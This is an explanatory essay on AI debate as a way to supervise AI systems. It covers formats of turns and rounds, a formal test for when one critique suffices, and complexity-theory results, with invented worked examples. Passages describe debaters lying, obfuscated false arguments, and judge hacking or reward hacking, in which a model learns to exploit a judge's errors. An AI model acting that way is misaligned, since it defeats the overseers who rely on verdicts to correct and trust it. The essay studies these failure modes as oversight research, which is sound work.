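# When a single critique is enough in AI debate, and when further rounds help

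## What is a round of debate, and when does an extra one count as helping?

AI debate is a way of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot check unaided. Two models argue opposing sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and researchers have since built many versions, which differ in length, among other things. The shortest useful version has an answer, one critique and a verdict. Longer versions let the first side reply to the critique, the second side reply to the reply, and so on. Every added speech takes computation and some of the judge's attention, so it matters whether the judge learns anything from it.

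Debate is meant to help people judge AI work that they can't easily check themselves, and AI agents already produce such work. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of them about a day's work or less for a world expert. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, while Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist knows enough to attempt more than a fraction of the set. These problems at least end in a number that someone can compare with another number. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Such a project involves many choices with several defensible options, and rules that aren't in the instructions, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics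 and then building the paper around the most surprising one. An expert who reads only the finished paper may be unable to tell that the agent did this.

### The debate game

Irving and colleagues rank tasks by what the human supervisor can still do. Some tasks a person can simply demonstrate. Others are beyond a person's own ability, but the person can recognise a good result (their example is a robot doing a backflip). Harder still are answers with flaws too subtle for the person to notice, so that a second system has to point them out. The second system may also be wrong, and then somebody has to point out the flaw in the alleged flaw. Debate is their attempt to put this regress to use. In its simplest form the game goes like this:

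1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins.
5. One side's gain is the other side's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The reward in the last step can be a fraction instead of a win or loss. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ask a judge model for eight independent verdicts on the same exchange. If six of the eight favour one side, that side earns 0.75 and its opponent 0.25.

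Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues describe as an empirical claim. Where it holds, a debater does best by telling the truth, because an equally capable opponent will expose a lie.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, arguing over where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and the judge has nothing to compare it with, so Alaska stands. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped listening here should choose Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which puts Alaska back in front. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and Bali leads again. The best-supported verdict changes with every statement, even though the judge reasons correctly each time from what has been said so far.

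Irving and colleagues let the exchange run until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. They do not stop it when the judge feels sure, because the judge in the example could have felt sure after the second statement and again after the third. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) supports this choice with evidence from human judges, who decided when to end each debate. In a third of the cases where the judge got the answer wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round or right after switching sides, before either debater could respond to the judge's latest reasoning.

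The holiday debate also leaves out a great deal, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. If Alice had used her second statement to abandon Alaska for Hawaii, she would have lost immediately, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues argue that long arguments are usually long because they go down many branches, whereas a debate follows one branch and relies on two strong opponents to pick the one that matters. An extra turn therefore takes one line of argument one reply deeper without developing the others.

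### Turns, rounds and formats

A turn is one speech by one side, and a round is one speech by each side, though the literature uses "round" loosely. Irving and colleagues call an exchange of two statements a "two round debate", and elsewhere use "a single round" for an entire play of the game. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, a debate of *k* rounds contains 2*k* messages, one from each side per round. Kenton and colleagues describe adding one rebuttal as an additional debate round. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, both debaters open with simultaneous statements, then the judge, the first debater and the second debater speak in rotation. Because "one more round" can mean one speech or two, counting turns is safer.

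Many recent experiments also give the two sides different jobs. A proposer gives an answer and defends it, and a critic examines the answer for flaws. Bob's "Bali" already works as a critique of "Alaska", since naming something better is one way of showing that an answer is not the best. With the answer counted as the first turn, the formats are these:

| Turns | Order of speeches | Who speaks last |
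|---|---|---|
| 2 (single critique) | answer, critique | critic |
| 3 | answer, critique, rebuttal | proposer |
| 4 | answer, critique, rebuttal, counter-rebuttal | critic |

Kenton and colleagues call the two-turn form AB and the three-turn form ABA. They use A for an answer that goes to the judge without a critique.

The right-hand column matters because a rebuttal both gives the judge new material and takes the last word away from the critic, so a difference between two and three turns could come from either change. Irving and colleagues saw a small effect of order in their first experiment, in which debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit, one at a time, to an image classifier acting as judge. With four pixels and a liar who had to name the false digit in advance, the honest side won 83.8% of games when it moved first and 86.7% when it moved second and so had the last move. They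 suggest having both sides speak simultaneously, or playing each question twice with the order swapped.

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues its case to the judge without an opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could read as much argument per round as in a debate, and the amount of text would not explain any difference in results. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the experiments show that judges do worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, a milder version, the model argues for whatever answer it came up with itself. It is easier for debate to outperform a consultant who has to defend the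 wrong answer half the time than one who always argues for the answer it found.

### A test for collapse

Some tasks are such that nothing after the first critique makes a difference. To say exactly what that means, suppose that both sides play perfectly: each always makes the argument most likely to win, with no limit on its ability to find it. Take a question, a judge and an answer *a*, and fix the number of turns in advance so that both sides know it. Let H be the judge's verdict on the finished exchange, 1 for accepting the answer and 0 for rejecting it. The verdict under perfect play with *k* turns, v(*k*), then comes from working backwards from the last speech:

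- v(2) is the smallest value of H(*a*, *c*) that the critic can reach by choosing a critique *c*.
- v(3) is the smallest value the critic can reach when the proposer will answer each *c* with the rebuttal *r* that makes H(*a*, *c*, *r*) as large as possible.
- v(4) adds a counter-rebuttal, which the critic again chooses to push the verdict down, and longer debates continue the alternation.

A question collapses to a single critique if v(*k*) = v(2) for every *k* greater than 2, and a task collapses if all its questions do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formal model of debate uses the same alternating turns, but also requires that the honest side be able to force the right outcome whatever the other side writes. Collapse doesn't guarantee a right outcome, because v(*k*) = v(2) also holds when the judge is wrong after one critique and just as wrong after ten more speeches.

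To apply the test to the holiday question, suppose that Alaska and Bali are the only destinations, and that the two points about passports are the only further arguments. With Alaska as the answer on trial, v(2) = 0, v(3) = 1 and v(4) = 0, and the value stays at 0 from there on. The question does not collapse, although comparing only two turns with four would show no difference. The three-turn debate ends in the wrong verdict, while the two-turn judge is right by luck, having never heard about the passport. So an extra turn can make a verdict worse, and it may take another turn to correct it.

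Irving and colleagues also mention Hawaii, which is both warm and inside the United States. If Bob can name it and Alice has no good objection, a perfect Bob in a three-turn debate anticipates the passport problem and names Hawaii instead of Bali. Alaska then loses at two turns and at every greater length. The debaters could still argue about passports, but that argument would no longer affect the result. Because a critic who expects a rebuttal picks a different critique, v(3) can also differ from the result of letting Bob prepare for a two-turn debate and then giving Alice an unannounced reply.

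No experiment has perfect players, so researchers use a rougher test, which is to remove the later turns and see whether the judge does worse. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did this on programming and logic puzzles and found no measurable change in the judge's performance. In the pairings of debater and judge where debate helped, the full and shortened debates led to the same verdict on 94–99% of questions. This agreement is more informative than the unchanged performance, because an average score can stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions.

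Such a result is weaker than collapse in the strict sense, because the model may have missed a decisive rebuttal, or found one that the judge ignored. The inference also fails in the other direction, since a rebuttal that improves verdicts may only be correcting a clumsy critique that a better critic would never have made. Irving and colleagues propose an easy additional check, asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If every new statement is still changing the judge's mind at the end of the debate, the debate has not settled the question.

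An extra round can improve a judge's accuracy and still not be worth the time it takes to read. Michael and colleagues scored their judges on the logarithm (base 2) of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they prolonged the debate. Under that rule, a judge who already gives the correct answer 80% has to reach about 83% for another round to be worthwhile. The 0.05 penalty is a choice, and a supervisor with less time would set it higher, but it is hard to avoid setting some penalty.

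### Better verdicts and better models

So far "helping" has meant helping the judge. Irving and colleagues, however, proposed debate as a training method. The models learn from the judge's verdicts, which serve as rewards, and after training they can answer a user without a debate. The goal is for the trained model to give better answers, and accurate verdicts are a means to that. For this reason Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training signal, uses the proposer's accuracy as its main measure. Kenton and colleagues record both kinds of accuracy, and they found that the rebuttal helped only with a judge they had deliberately weakened.

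A judge's verdicts can be mostly wrong and still be useful for training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of a model's 100 answers are right, and that a harsh judge accepts 30% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Only 36 of the 100 verdicts are correct, which is worse than tossing a coin. But a right answer receives three times the reward of a wrong one on average, so training on these verdicts can still push the model towards right answers. The opposite case is more worrying. A judge may do well on the model's current answers and then fail during training, as the model learns which of the judge's errors it can exploit. Researchers call this judge hacking. A rebuttal that changes very few verdicts at the start of training might still block such an exploit later, so Elasky and colleagues limit their finding to verdicts and leave open the value of rebuttals in training.

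### What it is about a task that matters

Four properties of a task affect whether turns after the first critique change the outcome. Argument depth is the number of successive replies the judge has to hear before the point is settled, so a judge who must learn about passports before ranking holiday destinations needs more replies than one who can rank them at sight. A task splits into parts when its answer rests on smaller claims that a critic can single out. For example, when the social-science agent of Li and colleagues defends an assumption by appealing to most of the published papers, the critic picks one of those papers to examine. Claims are easy to check when the judge can settle a dispute by looking, as with a line of arithmetic, without having to weigh one debater's word against the other's. Finally, honest and dishonest debaters may not face equal difficulty, because a dishonest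 one can sometimes produce an obfuscated argument, a long false argument whose flaw neither side can locate even if the honest side knows there is one.

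## What can more rounds decide if both sides argue perfectly?

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they take to solve, to work out what more rounds can decide under perfect play. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that has to finish quickly, then ask which questions H can get right after a given number of speeches.

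### One quantifier per speech

Here, "quickly" means in polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. For an input of size 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is a 31-digit number. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer unaided, so these are the only questions the judge can decide without hearing an argument.

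Some questions seem to lie outside P although a "yes" is easy to check. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of that size. But if someone names 300 people, the judge only has to look up 44,850 pairs. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a proof that can be checked this easily. In symbols, the question is ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*), meaning that some *x* makes the judge accept. A judge who hears a proposer and no critic can decide the questions in NP, because a perfect proposer will find the 300 people if they exist.

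Another question is whether the company could delete ten accounts so that no group of 300 mutual friends is left. The proposer can name ten accounts, but the judge can't confirm that no group survives without searching through every possible group. If a group does survive, a perfect critic names it, and the judge checks the pairs and rejects the answer. If no group survives, every critique fails. So the answer is yes exactly when there is a set of accounts *x* that the judge accepts whatever group *y* the critic names, written ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*). Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂P, which corresponds to an answer followed by a single critique.

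Some questions need a rebuttal. Suppose the company may protect ten accounts, and an attacker then deletes any ten of the others. Can the company choose which accounts to protect so that a group of 300 always survives? The proposer names the protected accounts, and the critic names the deletions. If the debate ended there, the judge would have to search the remaining network for a group of 300, which is the original hard problem. If the proposer names the group in a rebuttal, the judge only has to check it, and the form becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z*. Each further turn adds one more quantifier.

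| Speeches before the verdict | Form of the question | Class |
|---|---|---|
| none | H(*q*) | P |
| answer | ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*) | NP, also written Σ₁P |
| answer, critique | ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| answer, critique, rebuttal | ∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z* H(*q*, *x*, *y*, *z*) | Σ₃P |
| *n* speeches, with *n* fixed | *n* alternating quantifiers | ΣₙP |
| a number that grows polynomially with the question | equally many quantifiers | PSPACE |

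Irving and colleagues give this correspondence in their own table. The polynomial hierarchy consists of all the classes with a fixed number of speeches. PSPACE, in the last row, is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes.

### Why many turns reach PSPACE

Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved that open debates with polynomially many turns decide exactly the questions in PSPACE, according to Feigenbaum's *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (1998). Such debates cannot decide questions outside PSPACE because a computer can work out the result of perfect play by going through all possible debates one at a time, remembering only the one it is currently examining.

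The other direction is more surprising, because a computation with little memory can still take an exponential number of steps, far too many for anyone to read. The debaters get around this by repeatedly halving the part they disagree about. Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with counting primes. There are 172 primes up to 1,024, but suppose Alice says there are 173. She also has to say how many of them are at most 512, and she correctly says 97. This commits her to 76 primes in the upper half, which has only 75, so Bob points there. Alice now has to divide her 76 primes between 513–768 and 769–1,024. At least one of these two figures must be wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. After ten such exchanges, or twenty turns, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

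For primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, the same debate takes 200 turns, though no one could list all the numbers. The judge adds, subtracts and checks whether one number is prime. If Alice gives the true count at the start, Bob cannot win. The method also works for a long simulation if it involves no chance. Alice states the result at the end and at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains the error.

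The extra turns help here because each exchange halves the range in dispute. If the debate stopped after Bob's first critique, the judge would still have to count the primes between 513 and 1,024.

### A small debate in which the rebuttal corrects the verdict

The classes describe what some suitable judge could decide. This example shows how an extra turn affects the outcome with one particular judge. Suppose the proposer answers that a certain program finds the largest number in any list. The answer is correct, but the program is too long for the judge to read. The critic can choose between two critiques, and the proposer has two possible rebuttals to each. The judge accepts the answer if its confidence is above 0.5. The invented numbers below give that confidence at each point where the debate could end.

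| Critique | Without a rebuttal | After the better rebuttal | After the worse rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "It fails if all the numbers are negative." | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B: "Nobody has tested it on very long lists." | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

In a two-turn debate the critic chooses A, since 0.2 is lower than 0.6, and the judge wrongly rejects the answer. In a three-turn debate the critic has to think ahead. The proposer would meet A by quoting the line of code that deals with negative numbers, which lifts the judge's confidence to 0.9. Against B the proposer can reach only 0.7. The critic therefore switches to B, and the judge accepts the answer:

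- v(2) = min(0.2, 0.6) = 0.2
- v(3) = min(max(0.9, 0.3), max(0.7, 0.4)) = min(0.9, 0.7) = 0.7

Critique A is false and wins the shorter debate only because the proposer can't reply. Adding an unannounced rebuttal would give 0.9 instead of 0.7.

### Can a perfectly played extra turn do harm?

It can with a fixed judge, as the holiday question showed. But the classes in the table allow a different judge for each length of debate. If a judge H decides some set of questions correctly after two turns, a new judge H′ can read three speeches and ignore the third, so that H′(*q*, *x*, *y*, *z*) = H(*q*, *x*, *y*). The three-turn debate then decides the same questions. Everything in Σ₂P is therefore also in Σ₃P, and a longer debate with a suitable judge can decide whatever a shorter one can. A person may find it harder than an algorithm does to ignore a persuasive last speech.

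This argument guarantees only that nothing is lost. Whether the third turn adds any new questions is an open problem. The hierarchy collapses to level *k* if every level above *k* equals it. *Going deep, reaching further* (2026) describes the belief that the hierarchy doesn't collapse to any level as a generalisation of the belief that P ≠ NP. If it collapsed to level 2, every debate of fixed length would have a counterpart with one critique and the same outcome. The counterpart may need a different judge and much longer speeches, so this condition is looser than the collapse to a single critique defined earlier, which keeps the judge the same.

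If every three-turn debate could be converted into a two-turn debate, then so could every longer debate with a fixed number of turns. Swapping the sides shows that the conversion would also work for three-turn debates that the critic opens. A four-turn debate is the proposer's opening speech followed by one of these. Converting that part into two turns leaves three turns in total, which can then be converted into two. Repeating these steps would reduce a debate of any larger fixed length to two turns.

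Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that the hierarchy collapses if all NP problems have polynomial-size circuits, where a circuit is a fixed computation for inputs of one size (a trained neural network is an example). To see the idea in terms of debate, suppose that some circuit of manageable size could find a group of 300 mutual friends in any network that has one. In the example with protected accounts, the proposer would name the accounts and hand over the circuit in the same speech, and the critic would name the deletions. The judge would then run the circuit on what was left of the network and get the rebuttal without a third turn. A faulty circuit would not help a dishonest proposer, because the judge would still check the 300 people it produced. So the third turn is useful only if the judge can't work out the rebuttal without it, even with a tool that the proposer supplies in advance.

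Toda proved that every question in the hierarchy reduces to counting objects that are each easy to check, a result mentioned in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). So the hierarchy would also collapse if some fixed number of turns were enough for all such counting problems.

As of early December 2026, no one has proved whether the hierarchy collapses. A collapse to level 0 is equivalent to P = NP, so a proof that the hierarchy never collapses would also prove P ≠ NP. Fortnow described that question as still open on December 3. There is also no sign that anyone has proved a collapse. *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse*, from November 2026, still derives one from the unproved assumption about circuits. Also in November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but in Fortnow's judgement the proof provides no technique for separating the ordinary classes.

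Most theorists expect that the hierarchy doesn't collapse, but expectations of this kind can be wrong. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026. This hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem, takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for *n* true-or-false variables and some constant *c* > 0. The new algorithm still takes longer than polynomial time, so it doesn't show that P = NP.

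Even a proof either way would have limited practical value. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that P ≠ NP is compatible with programs that work well on the problems people care about. Similarly, a proof that the hierarchy collapses might rely on speeches too long to read, and if it doesn't collapse, one critique would still be enough for many everyday tasks.

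### Two games in which rounds do collapse

Theorists have proved that a short exchange can decide the same questions as a longer one in two models closely related to debate. Each model changes an assumption of ordinary debate.

Babai and Moran (1988) study a game between Merlin, a prover of unlimited ability, and Arthur, who doesn't trust him and whose moves are only coin tosses. A polynomial-time referee then reads the record and declares a winner. With best play, Merlin must win with probability above 2/3 if his claim is true and below 1/3 if it is false. Babai and Moran proved that a game with any constant number of moves, as long as there are at least two, decides the same questions as a two-move game in which Arthur tosses coins and Merlin replies. They also proved a stronger result, the Speedup Theorem: halving the number of moves doesn't change which questions the game can decide,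 as long as at least two moves remain.

The main step in the proof is to have Arthur toss his coins before Merlin moves, rather than after. On its own this would help Merlin, who could chohis move to suit the tosses. So the two play many copies of the game side by side, with Arthur tossing separately for each copy and Merlin having to make the same move in all of them. Suppose that Merlin is lying and that each of his possible moves would beat only one in ten of Arthur's tosses. In a single game he could look at the toss and pick a move that beats it. With 100 copies and a million moves to choose from, the chance that at least one of them wins more than half of the copies is below one in a trillion.

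This depends on replacing the critic with coin tosses. In debate, the critic reads the answer and then looks for its weakest point. A critic who had to speak first couldn't do this, and playing more copies doesn't generally make up for it. In ordinary debate, a critic can also defeat a false claim by presenting a counterexample that is easy to check. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos showed, in a result Babai and Moran discuss, that if Arthur–Merlin games of constant length could handle all questions of this type, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. The gap between 2/3 and 1/3 matters too, because the games become substantially more powerful without it.

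Reducing a game to two moves also requires the number of moves to be constant. Each halving lengthens the messages, so a game whose number of moves grows with the input can't be halved as many times as it would need. Feigenbaum recounts that Arthur–Merlin games with polynomially many moves decide everything in PSPACE, so coin tosses are as good as a strategic opponent, but only in long games.

In "Making Games Short" (1997), Feige and Kilian kept both rivals strategic but changed what they can see. A judge who can toss coins questions each rival privately, so neither knows what the other is asked or answers. Kol and Raz state in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (2014) that with one round of private questions and answers, such a judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. One private round can therefore decide the same problems as an open debate with polynomially many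 turns. Privacy helps the judge because a liar can't fit a story to what the rival has just said. But it also keeps either side from criticising what the other says, so the judge has to expose the liar by choosing the right questions.

As far as anyone knows, a few private rounds can't decide everything that many can. With polynomially many, the judge can decide everything in EXP, the class of questions answerable by an algorithm in exponential time, which most theorists believe is larger than PSPACE. Gutoski and Watrous noted in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (2004) that apparently little was known about intermediate numbers of rounds, and that even a constant number might give PSPACE, EXP or something between them.

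Extra private rounds can also reduce how much the judge has to read. Kol and Raz consider a computation made of *s* simple operations arranged in *d* successive layers. They construct a protocol with *r* rounds whose total message length is *d*^(1/*r*) times a factor that depends only on log *s*. If *d* is a million, *d*^(1/*r*) is 1,000,000 with one round, 1,000 with two and 100 with three. One round is enough to decide the question here, but a judge with limited time might well prefer three. In open debate, cross-examination can also reduce the amount of reading.

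### Having a winning argument and finding it

All these results concern what debaters could achieve if they always found the best argument. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) add that a correct answer may have a winning defence that the debaters have no way to learn, while a training method has to produce debaters who do learn it. They also doubt that AI's main advantage over people will be greater computing power. They think that where AI seems to solve very hard problems, as AlphaFold does with the shapes of proteins, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that nature produces.

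To study learning directly, Lechner and colleagues have two debaters face a series of questions. On each question, the proposer predicts yes or no, the two sides exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know the set of possible judges but not which one they have. They see the verdicts but never the true answers, and success is measured by how few wrong predictions the proposer makes.

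In the first example, the same question is asked repeatedly, and the proposer chooses between two arguments. The first always leads the judge to the true answer. After the second, the judge adopts whatever answer the critic gives. The proposer keeps the same answer and argument after a win and tries a different pair after a loss. Suppose the critic always repeats the proposer's answer. With probability 1/4, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. The critic and the judge then both agree with the proposer, who never has a reason to change. Over *T* questions, the expected number of wrong predictions is therefore at least *T*/4.

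This critic loses every time, yet it is optimal by the usual worst-case standard, because any critic would lose every time against a proposer who always had an unanswerable argument. Lechner and colleagues propose scoring the critic by regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided. Under that score, the best critic contradicts the proposer, and the expected number of wrong predictions falls to at most 1.5. The example is better evidence of a flaw in the standard than of a likely failure in training, because a critic that lost every round would normally try something else, and in this game it would then start winning at once.

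In the second example, which is harder to dismiss, the right answer is the same on all but one of the possible questions. The debaters know it, but they can't predict which argument will persuade the judge on a question they haven't seen before. Opposed debaters who each minimise their worst-case regret can still be wrong on half of the questions, whereas two debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake. The example is artificial, but the difficulty is realistic. A proposer can know the right answer and lose because it chose the wrong way to argue for it, which makes the verdict a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

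Mistakes by the judge can lead to many more wrong predictions. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every *d* there are problems that cooperating debaters can learn from a perfect judge with at most *d* wrong predictions, but on which *k* wrong verdicts force a number of wrong predictions proportional to *k* times *d*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels themselves, *k* wrong labels lead to about *k* mistakes, plus terms that matter less as *k* grows.

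Both examples with opposed debaters have only one argument and one response, so learning can fail even in the shortest debates. Adding turns increases what perfect debaters could prove to a suitable judge, but it does not by itself help real debaters discover which arguments win.

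## When can one pointed critique replace a long exchange?

In the debate about primes, Alice and Bob took twenty turns to get from a false count of 173 down to a single number, because Alice stated only one new figure at a time. She can shorten the debate to four turns by stating more figures at once. Suppose she wrongly counts 961 as prime, and her opening speech gives a running count of the primes at every multiple of 32. Her count is 162 up to 960, which is right, and 168 up to 992, which is one too many. Bob points to that block of 32 numbers. Alice then gives the running count at each number in the block, and it rises from 162 to 163 at 961. Bob points to 961, and the judge finds that it equals 31 × 31.

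If Alice gives the running count at every number from the start, Bob can point to 961 straight away, so a single critique is enough. The table shows how many figures she has to state besides the total.

| Parts per exchange | New figures per exchange | Exchanges | Turns | New figures in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 32 | 31 | 2 | 4 | 62 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 1 | 2 | 1,023 |

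If each exchange divides the disputed range into *n* parts, *l* exchanges can cover *n*^*l* steps. *BitVMX* (2024), a design for settling disputes about computations on Bitcoin, uses this rule. The two sides agree on *l* in advance. A larger *n* lets them finish in fewer rounds but requires them to publish more data in each.

Bob sends ten bits in total whether he chooses between two halves ten times or picks one of 1,024 numbers once. Only Alice has to write more, and the judge can skip almost all of it.

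Stating more figures at once to save turns becomes impractical for very long computations. For primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, halving takes 200 turns. Alice can cut this to ten by stating about a million figures at a time, but a two-turn debate would need more than 10³⁰ figures.

Halving has another drawback for computations other than counting. To describe the halfway point of a long computation, Alice has to state everything it holds in memory at that moment, which may be far more than one number. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) compares halving with a method it calls cross-examination, in which Alice writes out the whole computation and Bob points to one mistake. With halving, the judge's work grows roughly in proportion to the memory used times the logarithm of the number of steps, while with cross-examination it does not depend on the memory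 used.

### Judging a million gates by reading 23 bits

Cross-examination saves the judge a lot of reading, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They define the debate query complexity of a question as the fewest bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays perfectly. The judge may choose each bit after seeing the previous ones. Bits read from the question count as well as bits read from the debate, but the debaters can write any amount.

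Their main example is a circuit made of gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. An AND gate gives 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is. Everyone knows how the gates are connected. Alice and Bob disagree about the output of a circuit with *s* gates, and the debate goes like this:

1. Alice states the output and writes down the value of every gate, which takes *s* bits.
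2. Bob writes the number of one gate. A number that can pick out any of *s* gates takes log₂ *s* bits.
3. The judge reads Bob's number, the value Alice gave for that gate, and the values of the gate's two inputs. That makes log₂ *s* + 3 bits.
4. The judge rules against Alice if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if it is the output gate and its value differs from the output she stated. Otherwise Alice wins.

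If Alice's answer is right and she writes the true values, every gate's value follows from its inputs, so Bob has nothing to point to. If her answer is wrong, Bob can win by pointing to one gate. If some gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, he points to that gate. If every value does follow, then the gates fed directly by the question are right, the gates fed by those are right too, and so on up to the output. The output value then contradicts her answer, so Bob points to the output gate.

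Alice and Bob are debating the output of a circuit with three gates and the input 1, 0, 1, 1. Gate 1 is the AND of the first two bits, gate 2 is the AND of the last two, and gate 3 is the OR of gates 1 and 2. The true values are 0, 1 and 1, but Alice claims the output is 0. If she writes 0, 0, 0, Bob points to gate 2, where she has given the AND of two 1s as 0. If she writes 0, 1, 0, he points to gate 3. If she writes the true values, he points to gate 3 again, because its value of 1 contradicts the output she claimed.

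For a circuit with 1,048,576 gates, or 2²⁰, Bob's number takes 20 bits and the judge reads 23 bits in all. The debate takes two turns, while repeatedly halving the same computation would take about 20 exchanges, or 40 turns.

A patient judge could have evaluated all one million gates without any debate, so in this example cross-examination only saves work. Cross-examination becomes more powerful when Alice also supplies something hard to find. In the Facebook example, she could name 300 accounts and write out the check that they are all mutual friends, and Bob could dispute a single pair. The judge, who could never have found the group, then has to look up only that pair instead of all 44,850.

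The judge can't get by with much less reading. A judge who reads at most ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates. If any of the question's *n* bits might affect the answer, the judge has to be able to reach all of them, and so must read at least log₂ *n* bits. For a question of a million bits, that is about 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who chooses at random what to read, and is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time, must still read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits.

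They don't know of a natural problem that needs much more. Proving that a problem in NP requires log₂ *n* + 6 bits would also prove that any circuit for that problem has at least 8*n* gates. The best such bound they cite for a specific problem is about 5*n*, so proving even this small bound would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a second upper limit on how much the judge must read. It depends on the circuit's depth, which is the largest number of gates on any path from the question to the output. The debaters work back through the circuit from the output. Suppose the last gate is an AND and Alice says it outputs 0. If she is right, at least one of its inputs must be 0, so she points to one. If that input comes from an OR gate, both of that gate's inputs must be 0, so Bob points to one that he says is 1. They continue this way until they reach a bit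 of the question, which the judge looks up. The judge has read one bit per level and one bit of the question, so the debate query complexity is at most the depth plus 1.

For a balanced circuit with 20 levels and about a million gates, the walk requires the judge to read 21 bits instead of 23 and the debaters to write 20 bits instead of a million, but it takes 20 turns instead of two. For a circuit with a million gates and 1,000 levels, the walk also requires the judge to read more, 1,001 bits instead of 23.

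### Few bits read can still mean many turns

These results don't show that one critique is always enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write in one passage that a logarithmic number of "steps" is enough for any problem that debate can solve, but those steps are bits that the judge reads, and the debate itself may be much longer.

One lemma shows that a round can be removed if the judge never reads either side's message in it, however the debate goes. Later messages may have been replies to the unread ones, so the honest debater imagines some message from the opponent in the missing round and continues as if it had arrived. This works because the honest debater's strategy wins against every possible message, including the imagined one.

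Deleting all such rounds leaves at most 2^ℓ rounds, where ℓ is the number of bits the judge reads. With ℓ = 23, that allows 8,388,608 rounds. Each message in this model is a single bit, so Alice's list of gate values counts as about a million messages, although she can deliver it as one speech. The judge reads at most three of her values in any one debate, but the lemma doesn't shorten the list, because Bob can point anywhere in it and the judge might need any of the values.

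The paper's central theorem is that the questions with a debate query complexity of *O*(log *n*), meaning at most a fixed multiple of log *n*, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. PSPACE/poly is the class of questions that open debates with polynomially many turns can decide when the judge also has a reference table of manageable length, prepared in advance for each question size.

To prove that the judge needs to read only a little, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with an ordinary long debate and describe its judge as a circuit. After the debate ends, Alice writes out every gate of the computation the judge would have used to reach a verdict. Bob points to one gate, and the real judge checks only that gate. This keeps every turn of the original debate and adds one exchange at the end. For the other direction, they use the lemma about deleted rounds to show that a judge who reads *O*(log *n*)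 bits needs only polynomially many rounds. A table can record which bit to read next in every situation.

The protected accounts problem shows why the original turns have to stay. With cross-examination, once Alice has named the surviving group in her rebuttal, Bob points to two members who aren't friends, or to one he deleted. The judge has much less to check, but the debate now has four turns instead of three.

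Alice can't simply put her rebuttal in the first speech, because she doesn't yet know which accounts Bob will delete. Even in a network of 1,000 accounts, he has more than 10²³ choices. She needs the extra turn unless she can list a few groups, at least one of which always survives, or provide a circuit that finds a survivor.

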